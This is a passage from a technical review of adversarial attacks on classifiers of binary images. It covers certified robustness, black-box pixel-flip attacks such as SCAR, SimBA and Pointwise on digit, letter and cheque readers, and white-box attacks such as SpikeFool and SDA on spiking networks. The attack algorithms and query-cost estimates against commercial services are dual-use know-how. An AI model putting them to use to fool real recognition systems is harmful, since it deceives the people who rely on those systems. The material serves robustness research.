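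The median is 8, compared with 4 for the random flips of Lee and colleagues. Levine and Feizi attribute the advantage to the missing-pixel marker: a network can't distinguish a randomly changed pixel from an unchanged one, whereas a deleted pixel is marked as missing. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Levine and Feizi used greyscale digits and Lee and colleagues used binarized ones. But the deletion certificate holds whatever shade the attacker gives a pixel, and its formula is the same for black-and-white pixels. Since MNIST digits are already nearly binary, Levine and Feizi's median would probably be similar after binarization.

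A later paper, *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), derives an almost tight guarantee for this deletion method, meaning one that could be improved only slightly without further assumptions. It also extends the guarantee to whether a label stays among the top few predictions.

Random flips are a particular problem for images that are mostly black. On a digit with 100 white pixels, a flip probability of 0.2 removes about 20 of them and adds about 137 false ones. In an event recording with 327,680 pixels, nearly all of them empty, the same noise would add about 65,000 false events. One remedy would be to flip black pixels less often than white ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) presents what it describes as the first smoothing certificate for discrete data that takes this sparsity into account.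 The amount of computation needed for the certificate does not depend on the size of the input, which would matter for event recordings, although the network still has to label all the noisy copies.

### Lower and upper bounds

Every image has some smallest number of flips that changes its label. A successful attack with n flips shows that this number is at most n, and a certificate for r flips shows that it is at least r + 1. A failed attack establishes neither bound. If r + 1 is less than n, the smallest number could be anything from r + 1 to n.

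Levine and Feizi measured both bounds on the same smoothed classifier. They used the Pointwise attack, which adds random black and white specks until the label changes and then restores as many pixels as it can. They ran it on only 275 images because each query required 10,000 votes. The attack changed a median of 31 pixels, and the median certificate was 8, so the true median is probably between 9 and 31. The upper figure may well be too high, since Balkanski and colleagues found that Pointwise needs more flips than SCAR on ordinary networks.

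Levine and Feizi also argue that their certificate is tight because 8 pixels is close to the median of 9 that Pointwise needs on an undefended network. This compares a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's robustness with an upper bound on the undefended network's. It suggests that smoothing guarantees about as much robustness as an undefended network appears to have, but it does not show how close the certificate is to the smoothed classifier's actual robustness.

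Lee and colleagues used exhaustive search to find the exact robustness to one and two flips. They found that 95.4% of the test digits withstand any single flip, while the certificate covers 92.1%. For two flips the true figure is 92.6% and the certified one 77.4%, so about 15 of every 100 test digits are safe but not certified. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy must be at least 95.4%, since a digit counts as robust only if the classifier reads it correctly.

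The certificate is so cautious because it must hold for every possible network, including ones that no training would produce. Knowing more about the model makes a tighter guarantee possible. For small decision trees that use each binary feature at most once, Lee and colleagues could compute the worst attack exactly. In their tests on molecules described by 1,024 binary features, the general certificate's estimate of the prediction probability under attack differed from the exact value by an average of 0.36 for one flip and 0.40 for two.

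For a network without smoothing, usually only an upper bound is known for the minimum number of flips needed to fool it. When SCAR fools such a network with seven flips, the true minimum could be anywhere from one to seven. Trying all 307,720 single and double flips would show whether it is at least three, but this would have to be repeated for every image. If the attacker has to change the image before it is binarized, the distance of each pixel's grey value from the threshold can also provide a lower bound.

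## Black-box attacks on small images of characters

A better search can tighten the upper limit on the number of pixel flips needed to fool a classifier. For images of single characters, most of the evidence comes from experiments that Balkanski and colleagues published in 2020. They compared four black-box attacks: a plain greedy search, SCAR (their refinement of it), and SimBA and Pointwise, which other researchers had designed for greyscale and colour images.

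### Greedy search

The greedy attack begins with one query to get the original image's score. It then repeats three steps:

1. For every pixel p, submit a copy of the current image x′ with only p flipped.
2. Calculate the gain of p, which is the fall in the true class's score: F_y(x′) − F_y(x′ with p flipped).
3. Flip the pixel with the largest gain and keep that change.

The attack stops when the label changes or the flip budget runs out. In a targeted attack, the gain is instead the rise in the target class's score.

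Each flip on an MNIST digit takes 784 queries, so seven flips take about 5,500. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google's image-recognition service charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries in 2019. At that price, seven flips would cost about $8 per digit.

A 3 by 3 image is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose its left column is white and the rest is black, and the classifier has two classes and a linear score. The true class starts at 0.85, and the label changes once its score drops below 0.5. Because the score is linear, each pixel's gain doesn't depend on which others the attacker has already flipped:

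| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Centre | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Bottom | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first round takes nine queries and flips the bottom-right pixel, which lowers the score to 0.60. The second takes nine more and flips the top-left pixel, which lowers the score to 0.46 and changes the label. Including the query for the original image, the attack uses 19 queries and two flips. The second nine queries were unnecessary because the first flip had not changed the gains from flipping the other pixels, but a black-box attacker doesn't know that the classifier is linear.

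The bottom-right flip leaves a white speck well away from the white column. Plain greedy search produces easily visible noise like this.

### What SCAR adds

SCAR stands for Shaded Combinatorial Attack on Recognition systems. It makes three additions to the greedy attack, which Balkanski and colleagues call "Vanilla-SCAR".

The first addition hides the noise by limiting SCAR's search to the border between black and white, meaning pixels that have at least one pixel of the opposite colour among their eight neighbours. The other two additions save queries by having SCAR first check the eight neighbours of the last pixel it flipped and every pixel whose last measured gain was at least 0.1. If any of these pixels now has a gain of at least 0.1, SCAR flips the best one and skips the rest of the image. Otherwise it queries the whole border and flips the best pixel there, however small the gain.

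In the 3 by 3 example, the border consists of the left and middle columns. SCAR queries the original image and these six pixels, then flips the top-left one, which lowers the score to 0.71. In the second round, it checks that pixel's three neighbours and rechecks the three pixels that had gains above 0.1, including the one it just flipped. Flipping the bottom-left pixel lowers the score the most, to 0.59. The third round takes four queries and flips the bottom-middle pixel, lowering the score to 0.48. In total, SCAR uses 17 queries and three flips, compared with 19 queries and two flips for the plain greedy attack.

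The saving is much larger on a real digit. A straight stroke 3 pixels wide and 20 tall has 42 white pixels on its border and 50 black ones around it. A full search of the border therefore takes 92 queries instead of 784.

The two shortcuts probably help most near the end of an attack, because a confident network's score hardly moves at first. Suppose the score is a logistic function of a margin, as in a network with two classes, and the margin starts at 9. If every flip lowers the margin by 2, the first five flips have these gains:

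| Flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score afterwards | 0.9991 | 0.9933 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Gain | 0.0008 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.222 | 0.462 |

All five flips contribute equally to the final misreading, but only the last two pass the threshold of 0.1. SCAR would have to search the whole border for the first three. For the stroke above, if the fourth and fifth flips are next to earlier ones, SCAR would take about 300 queries, compared with 3,920 for the plain greedy attack.

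The shortcuts depend on pixels with large gains being close together and keeping those gains from one round to the next. Balkanski and colleagues illustrate both patterns with a single printed word, "idle", in an attack on the text-recognition program Tesseract. Most pixels with a large gain had a neighbour that did too, and the ranking of the pixels changed little between rounds. One printed word is weak evidence about handwriting, although SCAR's low query counts on digits and letters suggest that the patterns hold there too.

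Balkanski and colleagues use example images to support their claim that border flips are harder to see, but they did not test the images on people. The printed algorithm can also flip pixels that are not on the border, because it checks all eight neighbours of the last flipped pixel. If one of these neighbours has a large gain, flipping it could leave an isolated speck or a hole inside a stroke.

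### Pixels that matter only together

The classifier's ten-pixel combination lock defeats greedy search, but two pixels are enough. Suppose the true class has a score of about 0.9 unless two particular black pixels both turn white, which lowers it to 0.2. Flipping either pixel alone doesn't lower the score, so the greedy attack may use its whole budget on other pixels that lower it slightly. Testing every pair in a 784-pixel image would find the right one, but it would take 306,936 queries, about as many as 390 rounds of greedy search.

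Ordinary networks can behave this way because many have a max-pooling layer, which divides its input into small blocks and passes on only the largest value in each. If two values in a block tie for the largest, lowering one doesn't change the layer's output unless the other is lowered too. One of the networks that Balkanski and colleagues attacked has a max-pooling layer with 2-by-2 blocks.

A related problem arises when every possible flip would raise the true class's score. *GreedyPixel* (2025), an attack on colour photographs that also works pixel by pixel, is guaranteed only to converge to a "coordinate-wise optimum". No change to a single pixel can improve such an image, but changing two pixels may.

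When every available flip would set it back, the greedy attack of Balkanski and colleagues still makes the least harmful one. In the next round, it either finds a second flip that more than makes up for the first or undoes the first. If it undoes the first, it will then make the same choice again. Nothing in the printed algorithm prevents it from alternating between the two images forever, because undoing a flip never breaks the budget. A rule against flipping the same pixel twice would prevent this.

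These traps seem uncommon on small character images, since the greedy attack succeeded on nearly all of them within the budget. But it might still have used more flips than it needed.

### SimBA: keeping any flip that helps

SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) saves queries by choosing pixels at random instead of searching for the best one. Guo and colleagues designed it for colour photographs. In the version that works on single pixels, the attacker picks one colour value of one pixel at random and raises it by a fixed step ε. If the true class's score falls, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries lowering the value by ε, and leaves the value unchanged if that doesn't help either. The attacker repeats this with values not yet tried until the label changes.

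Balkanski and colleagues set SimBA's step size, ε, to 1, so each step flips a pixel. SimBA goes through the pixels in random order and keeps every flip that lowers the score. Since it tries each pixel only once, it uses at most 784 queries on a digit, as many as a single round of greedy search.

In the 3 by 3 example, suppose the random order begins with centre-left, top-right, centre, centre-right, top-middle, top-left and bottom-left. SimBA rejects the centre-right flip and keeps the other six, which lower the score to 0.45. This takes only eight queries, including the one for the original image, but flips more pixels than necessary. With a luckier order, SimBA could have changed the label with two flips and three queries.

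SimBA is effective on colour photographs partly because it can try both raising and lowering a pixel's value. Guo and colleagues found that for 73% of random pixel directions, either raising or lowering the value reduced the score. A binary pixel can change in only one direction, so if that change doesn't reduce the score, there is no opposite change to try.

The other is that a mediocre step adds little distance. Guo and colleagues measured changes by L2 distance and used steps of 0.2 in their main experiments. Changing 25 values by 0.2 produces an L2 distance of 1, the same as a single flip. On a photograph, SimBA can therefore accept many changes that help little, but on a binary image each one uses a whole flip. If half of all flips lower the score, SimBA would use up a budget of 20 flips in about 40 queries.

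### Pointwise: starting from a misread image

Pointwise works in the opposite direction. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, designed it to change as few pixels as possible using only the classifier's labels. It has two stages:

1. Add salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the classifier misreads the image.
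2. Go through the changed pixels one at a time and restore each to its original value if the classifier still misreads the image afterwards. Repeat until no more pixels can be restored.

Labels are enough for this attack because it starts from an image that is already misclassified after noise is added. Flipping a single pixel of the clean image rarely changes the label, but each restoration to the noisy image shows whether the wrong label remains.

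Balkanski and colleagues used the version of Pointwise in the software library Foolbox, which describes the second stage as a binary search between each pixel's altered and original values. On a greyscale image, this search can bring a pixel part of the way back to its original value. A binary pixel has no values in between, so the attacker can only restore it completely or leave it flipped.

Suppose the noise in the 3 by 3 example flips the top-left, top-right, centre, bottom-left and bottom-right pixels. The score falls to 0.28, though the attacker sees only that the label is wrong. The attacker then restores the top-left, top-right and centre pixels, in that order, which raises the score to 0.48 but leaves the label wrong. Restoring either bottom pixel would bring back the right label, so the attack ends with those two pixels flipped.

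With different noise, Pointwise might have ended with three flips. Flipping the top-left, bottom-left and bottom-middle pixels also changes the label, and restoring any one of them brings back the right label. Pointwise guarantees only that every remaining flip is necessary given the others, so a smaller set of different flips may exist.

Pointwise starts with many flips at once, so it can find pairs of pixels that greedy search misses. If the noise happens to flip two pixels that matter only together, the second stage will keep both flips and restore the other pixels.

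### Results on digits and letters

Balkanski and colleagues trained five kinds of model on binarized MNIST digits and five more on binarized lowercase EMNIST letters:

| Model | Description | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | One linear score per class | 91.9% | 80.9% |
| Support vector machine | Default settings of a standard software library | 94.1% | 87.5% |
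| Two-layer perceptron | Two layers of 512 units | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| CNN | Two convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| LeNet5 | A convolutional network design from 1998 | 99.0% | 94.3% |

They attacked ten correctly classified images from each class. Their discussion concentrates on the CNN for digits and LeNet5 for letters, which they describe as representative of the neural networks. The success rates count only attacks that stayed within the flip budget (a fifth of the writing's pixels):

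| Attack | Output the attacker needs | CNN, digits | LeNet5, letters | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Scores | Near 100% | Near 100% | Fewest |
| SCAR | Scores | Near 100% | Near 100% | Slightly more than greedy |
| Pointwise | Label only | About 85% | About 98% | Between SCAR and SimBA |
| SimBA | Scores | About 40% | About 65% | Most |

The greedy attack fooled the CNN on 80% of the digits with at most seven flips. SCAR's success rate was very close to the greedy attack's at every number of flips, and SCAR needed far fewer queries. SimBA reached its final success rates after very few queries. Balkanski and colleagues explain that it had run out of flips by then, so further queries could not help.

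On the digits, SCAR and Pointwise differ by about 15 images out of 100, which is too many to be due to chance. On the letters they differ by only about five out of 260, and both succeed on nearly every image. The comparison also favours SCAR, because it uses the classifier's scores and Pointwise doesn't. Against a service that returns only a label, SCAR and greedy search would have no score gains to compare, and Pointwise is the only one of the four attacks that would still work. Pointwise succeeds on most digits without the scores, which suggests that hiding them would not protect these networks.

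SimBA is a weak baseline for SCAR. Although Guo and colleagues describe the single-pixel version as an attack that aims to change few pixels, their main goal was to use few queries, and setting ε to 1 removes the small steps they used on photographs. A fairer test of SCAR's shortcuts would be a simple intermediate attack, such as querying 50 random border pixels each round and flipping the best one. Balkanski and colleagues did not try one, so it is hard to tell how much of SCAR's reduction in queries comes from remembering earlier gains and how much from searching a smaller area.

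Nobody knows how close the greedy attack came to the smallest possible number of flips on the CNN, but the minimum can be computed exactly for logistic regression, which gives each digit a linear score and converts the ten scores into probabilities. For each wrong digit, someone who has the weights can sort the pixels by how much each flip narrows the gap between the right digit's score and the wrong one's, then count how many flips from the top of the list close the gap. The smallest of the nine counts is the minimum. Balkanski and colleagues do not compare this minimum with the greedy attack's total, which would show how many unnecessary flips the attack makes, at least on a linear model.

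### Handwritten numbers

They next attacked a network that reads whole numbers from the ORAND-CAR-A cheque images. It combines a convolutional layer with three LSTM (long short-term memory) layers, which process a sequence step by step while carrying information forward. The LSTM layers run through the image in both directions, and the network outputs a string of digits. Its training method does not require anyone to mark where each digit begins. Its precision on the test images was 85.7%, which would have won a 2014 competition on the same data.

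Greedy search is very expensive on images of this size, which have about 50,000 pixels. Flipping one pixel takes 50,000 queries and flipping seven takes 350,000, which would cost $525 at Google's 2019 price. The number of queries SCAR needs depends instead on the length of the border, so blank paper doesn't increase it.

The attacks ranked much as they did on single digits. SCAR and the greedy attack again succeeded on nearly all images. Pointwise had a high success rate and used few queries, but it needed more flips than either. SimBA succeeded less than 20% of the time.

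SimBA did even worse on multi-digit numbers than on single digits because it scattered its pixel flips across the whole number. Damage to one digit does not affect the classification of the others, and the flip limit is only high enough to change about one character. On a five-digit number, 20 scattered flips average about four per digit.

A lower score doesn't always mean that the network is close to misreading a number. Suppose the network's score for a five-digit number is the product of its scores for the separate digits. If an attacker lowers every digit's score from nearly 1 to 0.8, the number's score falls to about 0.33, but the network still reads every digit correctly. Lowering just one digit's score to 0.33 gives the number about the same score and may well change the reading. SCAR avoids some of this waste by first checking the neighbours of the last pixel it flipped, which tends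 to keep its flips on one digit.

### Later attacks and newer models

Two years after SCAR, *A Black-Box Attack on Optical Character Recognition Systems* (Bayram and Barner, 2022) proposed another attack designed for binary images, the efficient combinatorial black-box adversarial attack (ECoBA). Bayram and Barner tested it on three classification networks and two datasets, probably MNIST and EMNIST, the only image collections in the paper's reference list. Their results are evidence from a second research group that black-box attacks can fool classifiers of binary characters, but they apparently don't cover a new kind of image.

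Research on attacks that change few pixels has otherwise concentrated on greyscale and colour. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses random search, which proposes random changes to the current attack and keeps those that help. The paper reports that this method beat the black-box attacks it was compared with, and even the white-box ones, for several models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Random search could compete strongly with SCAR on binary images. It can find combinations of pixels that greedy search misses if it changes several at once, and it doesn't need to query every pixel before making a change.

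Attacks on newer OCR systems adjust the shades of pixels instead of flipping them between black and white. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the text the system returns. In each round, the attacker changes the image slightly in several random directions, measures how similar the returned text is to a reference string, and uses the differences in similarity to estimate which shades to change. A limit on L∞ distance keeps every pixel close to its original shade, so the method would not work directly on binary images, where pixels can only be black or white.

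The published results for SCAR on characters and handwritten numbers therefore come from models built in 2020 or earlier. None of those models is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models. No one appears to have tested whether seven flips, or some other small number, would fool a recent character reader on most images.

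## White-box attacks and how they compare with black-box ones

Black-box attacks use most of their queries to find which pixel to flip. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can estimate the effect of every possible flip at once by computing a gradient. But these estimates are rough, and white-box attacks on binary inputs differ mainly in how they handle the errors.

### How well a gradient predicts a flip

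Let M be the margin, meaning the true class's output minus the highest output of any other class. The label changes when M falls below zero. Let g_i be the slope of M at pixel i, which is one entry of the gradient. A flip adds 1 to a black pixel and subtracts 1 from a white one, so in both cases it changes the pixel by 1 − 2x_i. If the slope stayed the same over the whole step, the flip would change the margin by

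(1 − 2x_i) · g_i

A negative value means the flip should help the attacker. One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every pixel.

The true change is 1 − 2x_i times the average slope between the pixel's old value and its new one. The estimate uses the slope at the old value only, so it is wrong whenever the slope changes along the way. Suppose a classifier has two black pixels and the margin

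M = 0.5 − 0.1 tanh(10x₁) − 0.6x₂

The function tanh rises steeply from 0 and then levels off at 1. At (0, 0), the slope is −1 for the first pixel and −0.6 for the second:

| Pixel flipped | Predicted margin | Actual margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.5 | 0.4 | Unchanged |
| Second | −0.1 | −0.1 | Changed |

The first pixel ranks higher by gradient, but only the second changes the label when flipped. The first pixel's slope is almost zero once its value reaches 0.3, so most of the change from 0 to 1 has almost no effect. Trying both flips on the classifier would reveal the mistake with two queries.

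An attack that relies on the gradient can also miss a useful pixel. If the margin contains the term −1.2 max(0, x₃ − 0.5), the slope for the third pixel is zero at 0, yet flipping that pixel lowers the margin by 0.6. Rectified linear units, a standard component of neural networks, have this shape. Testing the pixels that the gradient ranks as most promising doesn't help, because a pixel with a slope of zero isn't among them.

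### Turning gradients into flips

The simplest remedy is to flip one pixel, recompute the gradient and repeat. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues designed for greyscale images in 2015, works this way. For each pixel, it combines two slopes, how fast the target class's output rises and how fast the other outputs fall, and it skips pixels for which either slope has the wrong sign. It can then set the chosen pixel to full brightness, which in a binary image flips it from black to white.

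In the example above, an attack that followed the slopes like this would flip the first pixel, recompute the slopes, and then flip the second pixel, which now has the steepest slope. It would succeed, but with two flips when one was enough. JSMA can also pick pixels in pairs, but it scores each pair by adding the two pixels' slopes, so it still misses pixels that matter only together.

Another remedy lets projected gradient descent (PGD) accumulate small steps that would otherwise disappear when the attacker rounds the image back to black and white. Büchel, Hu and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Networks for Event-Based Vision*, an earlier version of the SpikeFool paper. The attack keeps two copies of the input, one with fractional values and one with those values rounded. It computes the gradient on the rounded copy but applies the step to the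 fractional one, as if rounding had a slope of 1. This is called a straight-through gradient. Six steps of 0.1 in the same direction take a black pixel from 0 to 0.6, which rounds to white.

This attack tends to flip more pixels than it needs to. The later version of the paper therefore adds a search that sorts the pixels by how far their fractional values have moved, then flips them in that order, starting from the original input, until the label changes. This reduces the number of flips but takes a lot of computation.

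Büchel and colleagues also tried giving each pixel a probability p of being white and adjusting the probabilities instead of the pixels. To sample a pixel, their "probabilistic PGD" draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and computes

x = σ((log r − log(1 − r) + log p − log(1 − p)) / T)

where σ is the logistic function and T = 0.01. Dividing by such a small T pushes the result very close to 0 or 1. It is close to 1 when r is greater than 1 − p, which happens with probability p, as intended. Since x depends smoothly on p, the attack can compute how the loss changes with each probability. It averages this over ten samples per step, which makes it slow.

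### Gradients in spiking networks

Most white-box attacks on binary inputs target spiking neural networks, where even computing a gradient is a problem. Each unit has a membrane potential u, a running total of its input that partly leaks away between time steps. When u reaches a threshold V, the unit sends out a pulse and u returns to zero:

u[t] = τ · u[t−1] · (1 − s[t−1]) + input[t]

Here s is 1 if the unit fired and 0 if it didn't, and τ is the share of the potential that remains after each step.

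With τ = 0.5, V = 1 and a constant input of 0.6, the potential goes from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, and the unit fires at the third step. It still first fires at the third step if the input is raised to 0.61, but fires at the second if the input is raised to 0.67. Because the output stays constant and then jumps, its true slope is zero almost everywhere, and so is any gradient that passes through such units.

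Researchers get around this with a surrogate gradient. The network still fires normally, but the backward pass replaces the slope of the firing function with a smooth or box-shaped bump around the threshold. The bump has to be wide enough for more than a few units to pass on a gradient, but narrow enough for that gradient to reflect how the output changes.

The surrogate also complicates the idea of a white-box attack. Someone who extracts the weights from a device can reproduce everything the network does, but the device doesn't store the surrogate used in training. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* proposes choosing the surrogate from the network's own behaviour. If the potentials in part of a network have a standard deviation of σ, the slope is

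(1 / (√(2π) σ)) · exp(−(u − V − 0.5σ)² / (2σ²))

This is a bell curve whose width matches the spread of the potentials. Its shift of 0.5σ to the right compensates for most potentials lying below the threshold, where they would otherwise dominate the gradient. The paper calls this the potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG).

### Flipping at random when the gradient vanishes

Surrogates don't always prevent the gradient from vanishing. *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) found that, for a network trained with mean squared error (the average squared gap between the outputs and their targets), every entry of the first gradient was zero for 130 of 500 N-MNIST recordings. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the number rose to 256.

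Their attack has one rule for usable gradients and another for gradients that are zero everywhere. For a usable gradient, it scales the absolute values of the entries to between 0 and 1 and selects each pixel with the resulting probability. It then flips a selected pixel only if the gradient's sign points towards the pixel's other value. The sampling removed more than 96% of the non-zero entries, so each round flipped only a small share of the pixels with non-zero gradients.

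When the whole gradient is zero, the attack flips each pixel with probability γ to try to reach an input where the gradient is informative again. Liang and colleagues recommend γ = 0.05. Their N-MNIST inputs have 34 × 34 × 2 × 15 = 34,680 pixels, so a single random round flips about 1,730 of them. This solves the vanishing gradient problem, but the attack is no longer sparse.

Against the network trained with mean squared error, the untargeted attack produced a wrong label for 97.4% of N-MNIST recordings, and the targeted attack produced the chosen wrong label for 99.4%. A targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so the untargeted attack was evidently not the best one available.

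Against the network trained with cross-entropy, the attack succeeded 90.1% of the time when untargeted and 16.8% when targeted. Liang and colleagues trace the difference to the second-to-last layer, which fired more pulses in that network as the attack went on. They made a copy of the network with a higher firing threshold in that layer, computed the attack on the copy, and used the resulting recordings against the original. This raised untargeted success to almost 100%. The low targeted rate therefore partly reflected a weakness of the attack, at least on some datasets, so taking it as a sign of robustness would have been a mistake.

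### SpikeFool

SpikeFool adapts SparseFool, an attack that changes few pixels in ordinary images. It treats the boundary between two labels as flat near the current input. For each wrong class k, let f_k be that class's output minus the true class's output, and let w_k be the gradient of this difference. The estimated distance to the boundary with class k is |f_k| / ‖w_k‖, where ‖w_k‖ is the length of the gradient, and the attack takes the step

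max(|f_k|, η) · w_k / ‖w_k‖²

towards the nearest boundary. This locates the boundary but changes many pixels a little. A second stage then tries to cross the same flat boundary by changing only the pixels with the largest slopes, keeping every value between 0 and 1. SpikeFool rounds the result and repeats the process from there.

The attack needs a minimum step η because a spiking network's outputs are counts of pulses, which can tie. If the true class and a wrong class both have seven pulses, f_k is zero. Without a minimum, the step would also be zero and the attack would get stuck, even if the network still resolved the tie in favour of the true class. A larger η prevents this but makes the steps less precise. Another setting, λ, gives the fewest flips at its lowest value, 1, but the success rate is slightly lower there.

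On a linear classifier, the best strategy is to change the pixels with the largest slopes first. In a neural network, how well this works depends on how flat the decision boundary is, and SpikeFool does not test individual pixel flips to check this.

Büchel and colleagues compared SpikeFool with the two forms of PGD on 1,000 N-MNIST recordings, each divided into 60 frames:

| Attack | Success rate | Median flips | Median queries | Median time |
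|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with straight-through gradient | 48.6% | None | 1,052 | 73 s |
| Probabilistic PGD | 100% | 839 | 1,091 | 89 s |
| SpikeFool, η = 0.2 | 99.8% | 254 | 45 | 30 s |
| SpikeFool, η = 0.5 | 99.9% | 268 | 26 | 13 s |

SpikeFool needs fewer flips than either. But the figures for probabilistic PGD come from the later version of the paper, and the earlier version reported a success rate of only 54.5%. Because the baseline improved so much between versions, its results are weak evidence of the limits of that kind of attack. Query counts also understate how much computation SpikeFool needs. Each query takes about ten times as long as one of PGD's, probably because each step needs gradients for all the wrong classes.

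With η = 0.5, SpikeFool added 214 events per recording on average and removed only 7.6. It concentrated the additions at the start of the recording. Büchel and colleagues think this is because the units in their network don't leak, so an early event can contribute to a pulse at any later time. Attacking a network with leaky units might require a different pattern of changes.

### The sparse dynamic attack

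The sparse dynamic attack (SDA) in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* does test individual flips. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the margin.
2. Among the pixels not yet flipped, shortlist those with the steepest slopes in the right direction. The shortlist has 10 pixels in the first round, 20 in the second, 30 in the third and so on.
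3. Flip each shortlisted pixel on its own, record the change in the margin, and undo the flip.
4. Flip all the pixels that passed this test at once.

The rounds continue until the label is wrong. In the two-pixel example, the third step would reject the misleading ranking, because it measures a fall in the margin of 0.1 for the first pixel and 0.6 for the second. But SDA would still flip both pixels in the fourth step, since each flip lowers the margin. The rule as printed even accepts flips with no measured effect.

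A final stage therefore removes unnecessary flips. SDA sorts the flipped pixels by their recorded effect and uses a binary search to find how many of the weakest it can restore while keeping the label wrong. With 100 flips, this takes about seven tests. SDA first tries restoring the weakest 50, then tries 75 if the label is still wrong and 25 if it isn't.

In the example, it would restore the first pixel and leave one flip. The search can miss pixels that could be restored, because it assumes that if restoring 50 pixels brings back the right label, restoring any larger number will too, and because it relies on effects measured before later flips changed the image. The Pointwise attack tries to restore every pixel individually, which is more thorough but needs many more tests.

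The growing shortlist keeps the amount of computation moderate. Twelve rounds take 10 + 20 + … + 120 = 780 trial flips, and SDA averaged 12.3 rounds on CIFAR10-DVS. The trials within a round don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.

### SDA and earlier attacks on N-MNIST

The paper also tested four attacks on 100 N-MNIST recordings, using ten frames per recording and a network with 99.6% accuracy. GSAttack changes the raw events by a sampling method similar to that of probabilistic PGD. The last two columns show how often each attack succeeded with fewer than 800 flips, first with the surrogate used in training and then with PDSG:

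| Attack | Success, no flip limit | Median flips | Under 800, training surrogate | Under 800, PDSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 91% | 1,162 | 18% | 34% |
| GSAttack | 91% | 2,905 | 0% | 0% |
| SpikeFool | 97% | 356 | 93% | 27% |
| SDA | 100% | 171 | 93% | 99% |

The difference between 97% and 100% could easily be due to chance with only 100 recordings. The difference in flips is much larger, and SpikeFool's three failures are too few to affect its median much. In one recording of a 5 that both attacks turned into an 8, SDA changed 144 pixels and SpikeFool changed 321.

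Most of SDA's advantage over SpikeFool on N-MNIST seems to depend on its surrogate, PDSG, so it is less clear how much comes from a better search. In the tests without a flip limit, SDA used PDSG while SpikeFool apparently used the training surrogate. When both used the training surrogate, they tied at 93% within 800 flips, and within 200 flips SDA succeeded on 23% and SpikeFool on 15%. PDSG raised SDA's success rate within 200 flips to 63%. SpikeFool can't get the same benefit by switching to PDSG, which lowers its success rate within 800 flips to 27%.

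The median for Liang and colleagues' attack is suspiciously close to 1,156, which is 5% of the 23,120 pixels in these recordings. If the test used their recommended γ of 0.05, a single round of random flips would account for nearly all the changes in a typical success. This apparent gradient attack on N-MNIST may therefore consist largely of random flips.

The SpikeFool paper reported a median of 254 flips, compared with the 356 measured here. These results don't contradict each other, because the earlier test used six times as many frames and a different network, which had only 85% accuracy.

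### What each part of SDA contributes

An ablation adds or removes parts of a method to see how much each one matters. For SDA, the paper started with the shortlist alone and added the other parts in turn, on CIFAR10-DVS recordings:

| Version | Success with under 800 flips | Mean flips | Median flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist by gradient only | 69% | 656 | 450 |
| + gradient of the margin | 72% | 679 | 450 |
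| + testing by real flips | 75% | 568 | 389.5 |
| + removing unnecessary flips | 78% | 521 | 351.5 |
| + PDSG | 82% | 458 | 303 |

(The flip counts come from runs without a limit.)

The median number of flips falls by a third overall. Testing by real flips lowers it by 13%, removing unnecessary flips by a further 10%, and PDSG by another 14%. The first reduction comes from measuring the effects of flips instead of relying on gradients, so it is direct evidence that a gradient's error over a full step matters in practice.

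The parts were always added in the same order, so the table doesn't show what each would achieve alone. Removing unnecessary flips might help far more in a version that never tests flips before making them. There is also no version with a random shortlist, which would have shown how much the gradient contributes. An attack that tested a few hundred random pixels per round could run without access to the parameters, and comparing its number of flips with 303 would be a good measure of how much that access helps.

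### How fast the number of queries grows

Büchel and colleagues chose white-box attacks partly because they considered black-box search impractical for event recordings. They write that SCAR scales badly because the number of queries "grows exponentially" with the size of the input. This is true of exhaustive search but not of greedy search, which SCAR refines.

An exhaustive search over d pixels with no limit on the number of flips has to test 2^d images, so each extra pixel doubles the work. In a greedy attack, doubling the number of pixels only doubles the work in each round. If the number of flips needed also doubles, the total work quadruples, which is quadratic growth. This agrees with Liang and colleagues, who calculate the work in trial-and-error attacks as the number of iterations times the number of positions searched.

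Greedy search is still very expensive on large inputs. The table below assumes that it would need seven flips on a digit and as many as SDA's median on the recordings:

| Input | Pixels, or queries per round | Flips | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 7 | 5,488 |
| N-MNIST, ten frames | 23,120 | 171 | About 4 million |
| CIFAR10-DVS, ten frames | 327,680 | 303 | About 99 million |

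One full pass over a CIFAR10-DVS recording takes about 420 times as many queries as SDA uses for twelve rounds of trial flips. The pass would cost $492 at Google's 2019 price and yield a single flip. At 1,000 queries per second, making all 303 flips this way would take more than a day.

Büchel and colleagues are therefore right that plain greedy search is impractical against a remote service with inputs this large. But the number of queries grows slowly enough that an attacker can use shortcuts to reduce it. Testing a random 1% of the positions in each round would cut the queries per round a hundredfold, perhaps with only a moderate increase in flips. No such shortcut would make exhaustive search feasible. SCAR's shortcut, searching only the borders between black and white, would probably help less with event recordings than with writing, because every isolated event is surrounded by empty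 positions that all count as border.

### Both families on binary digits

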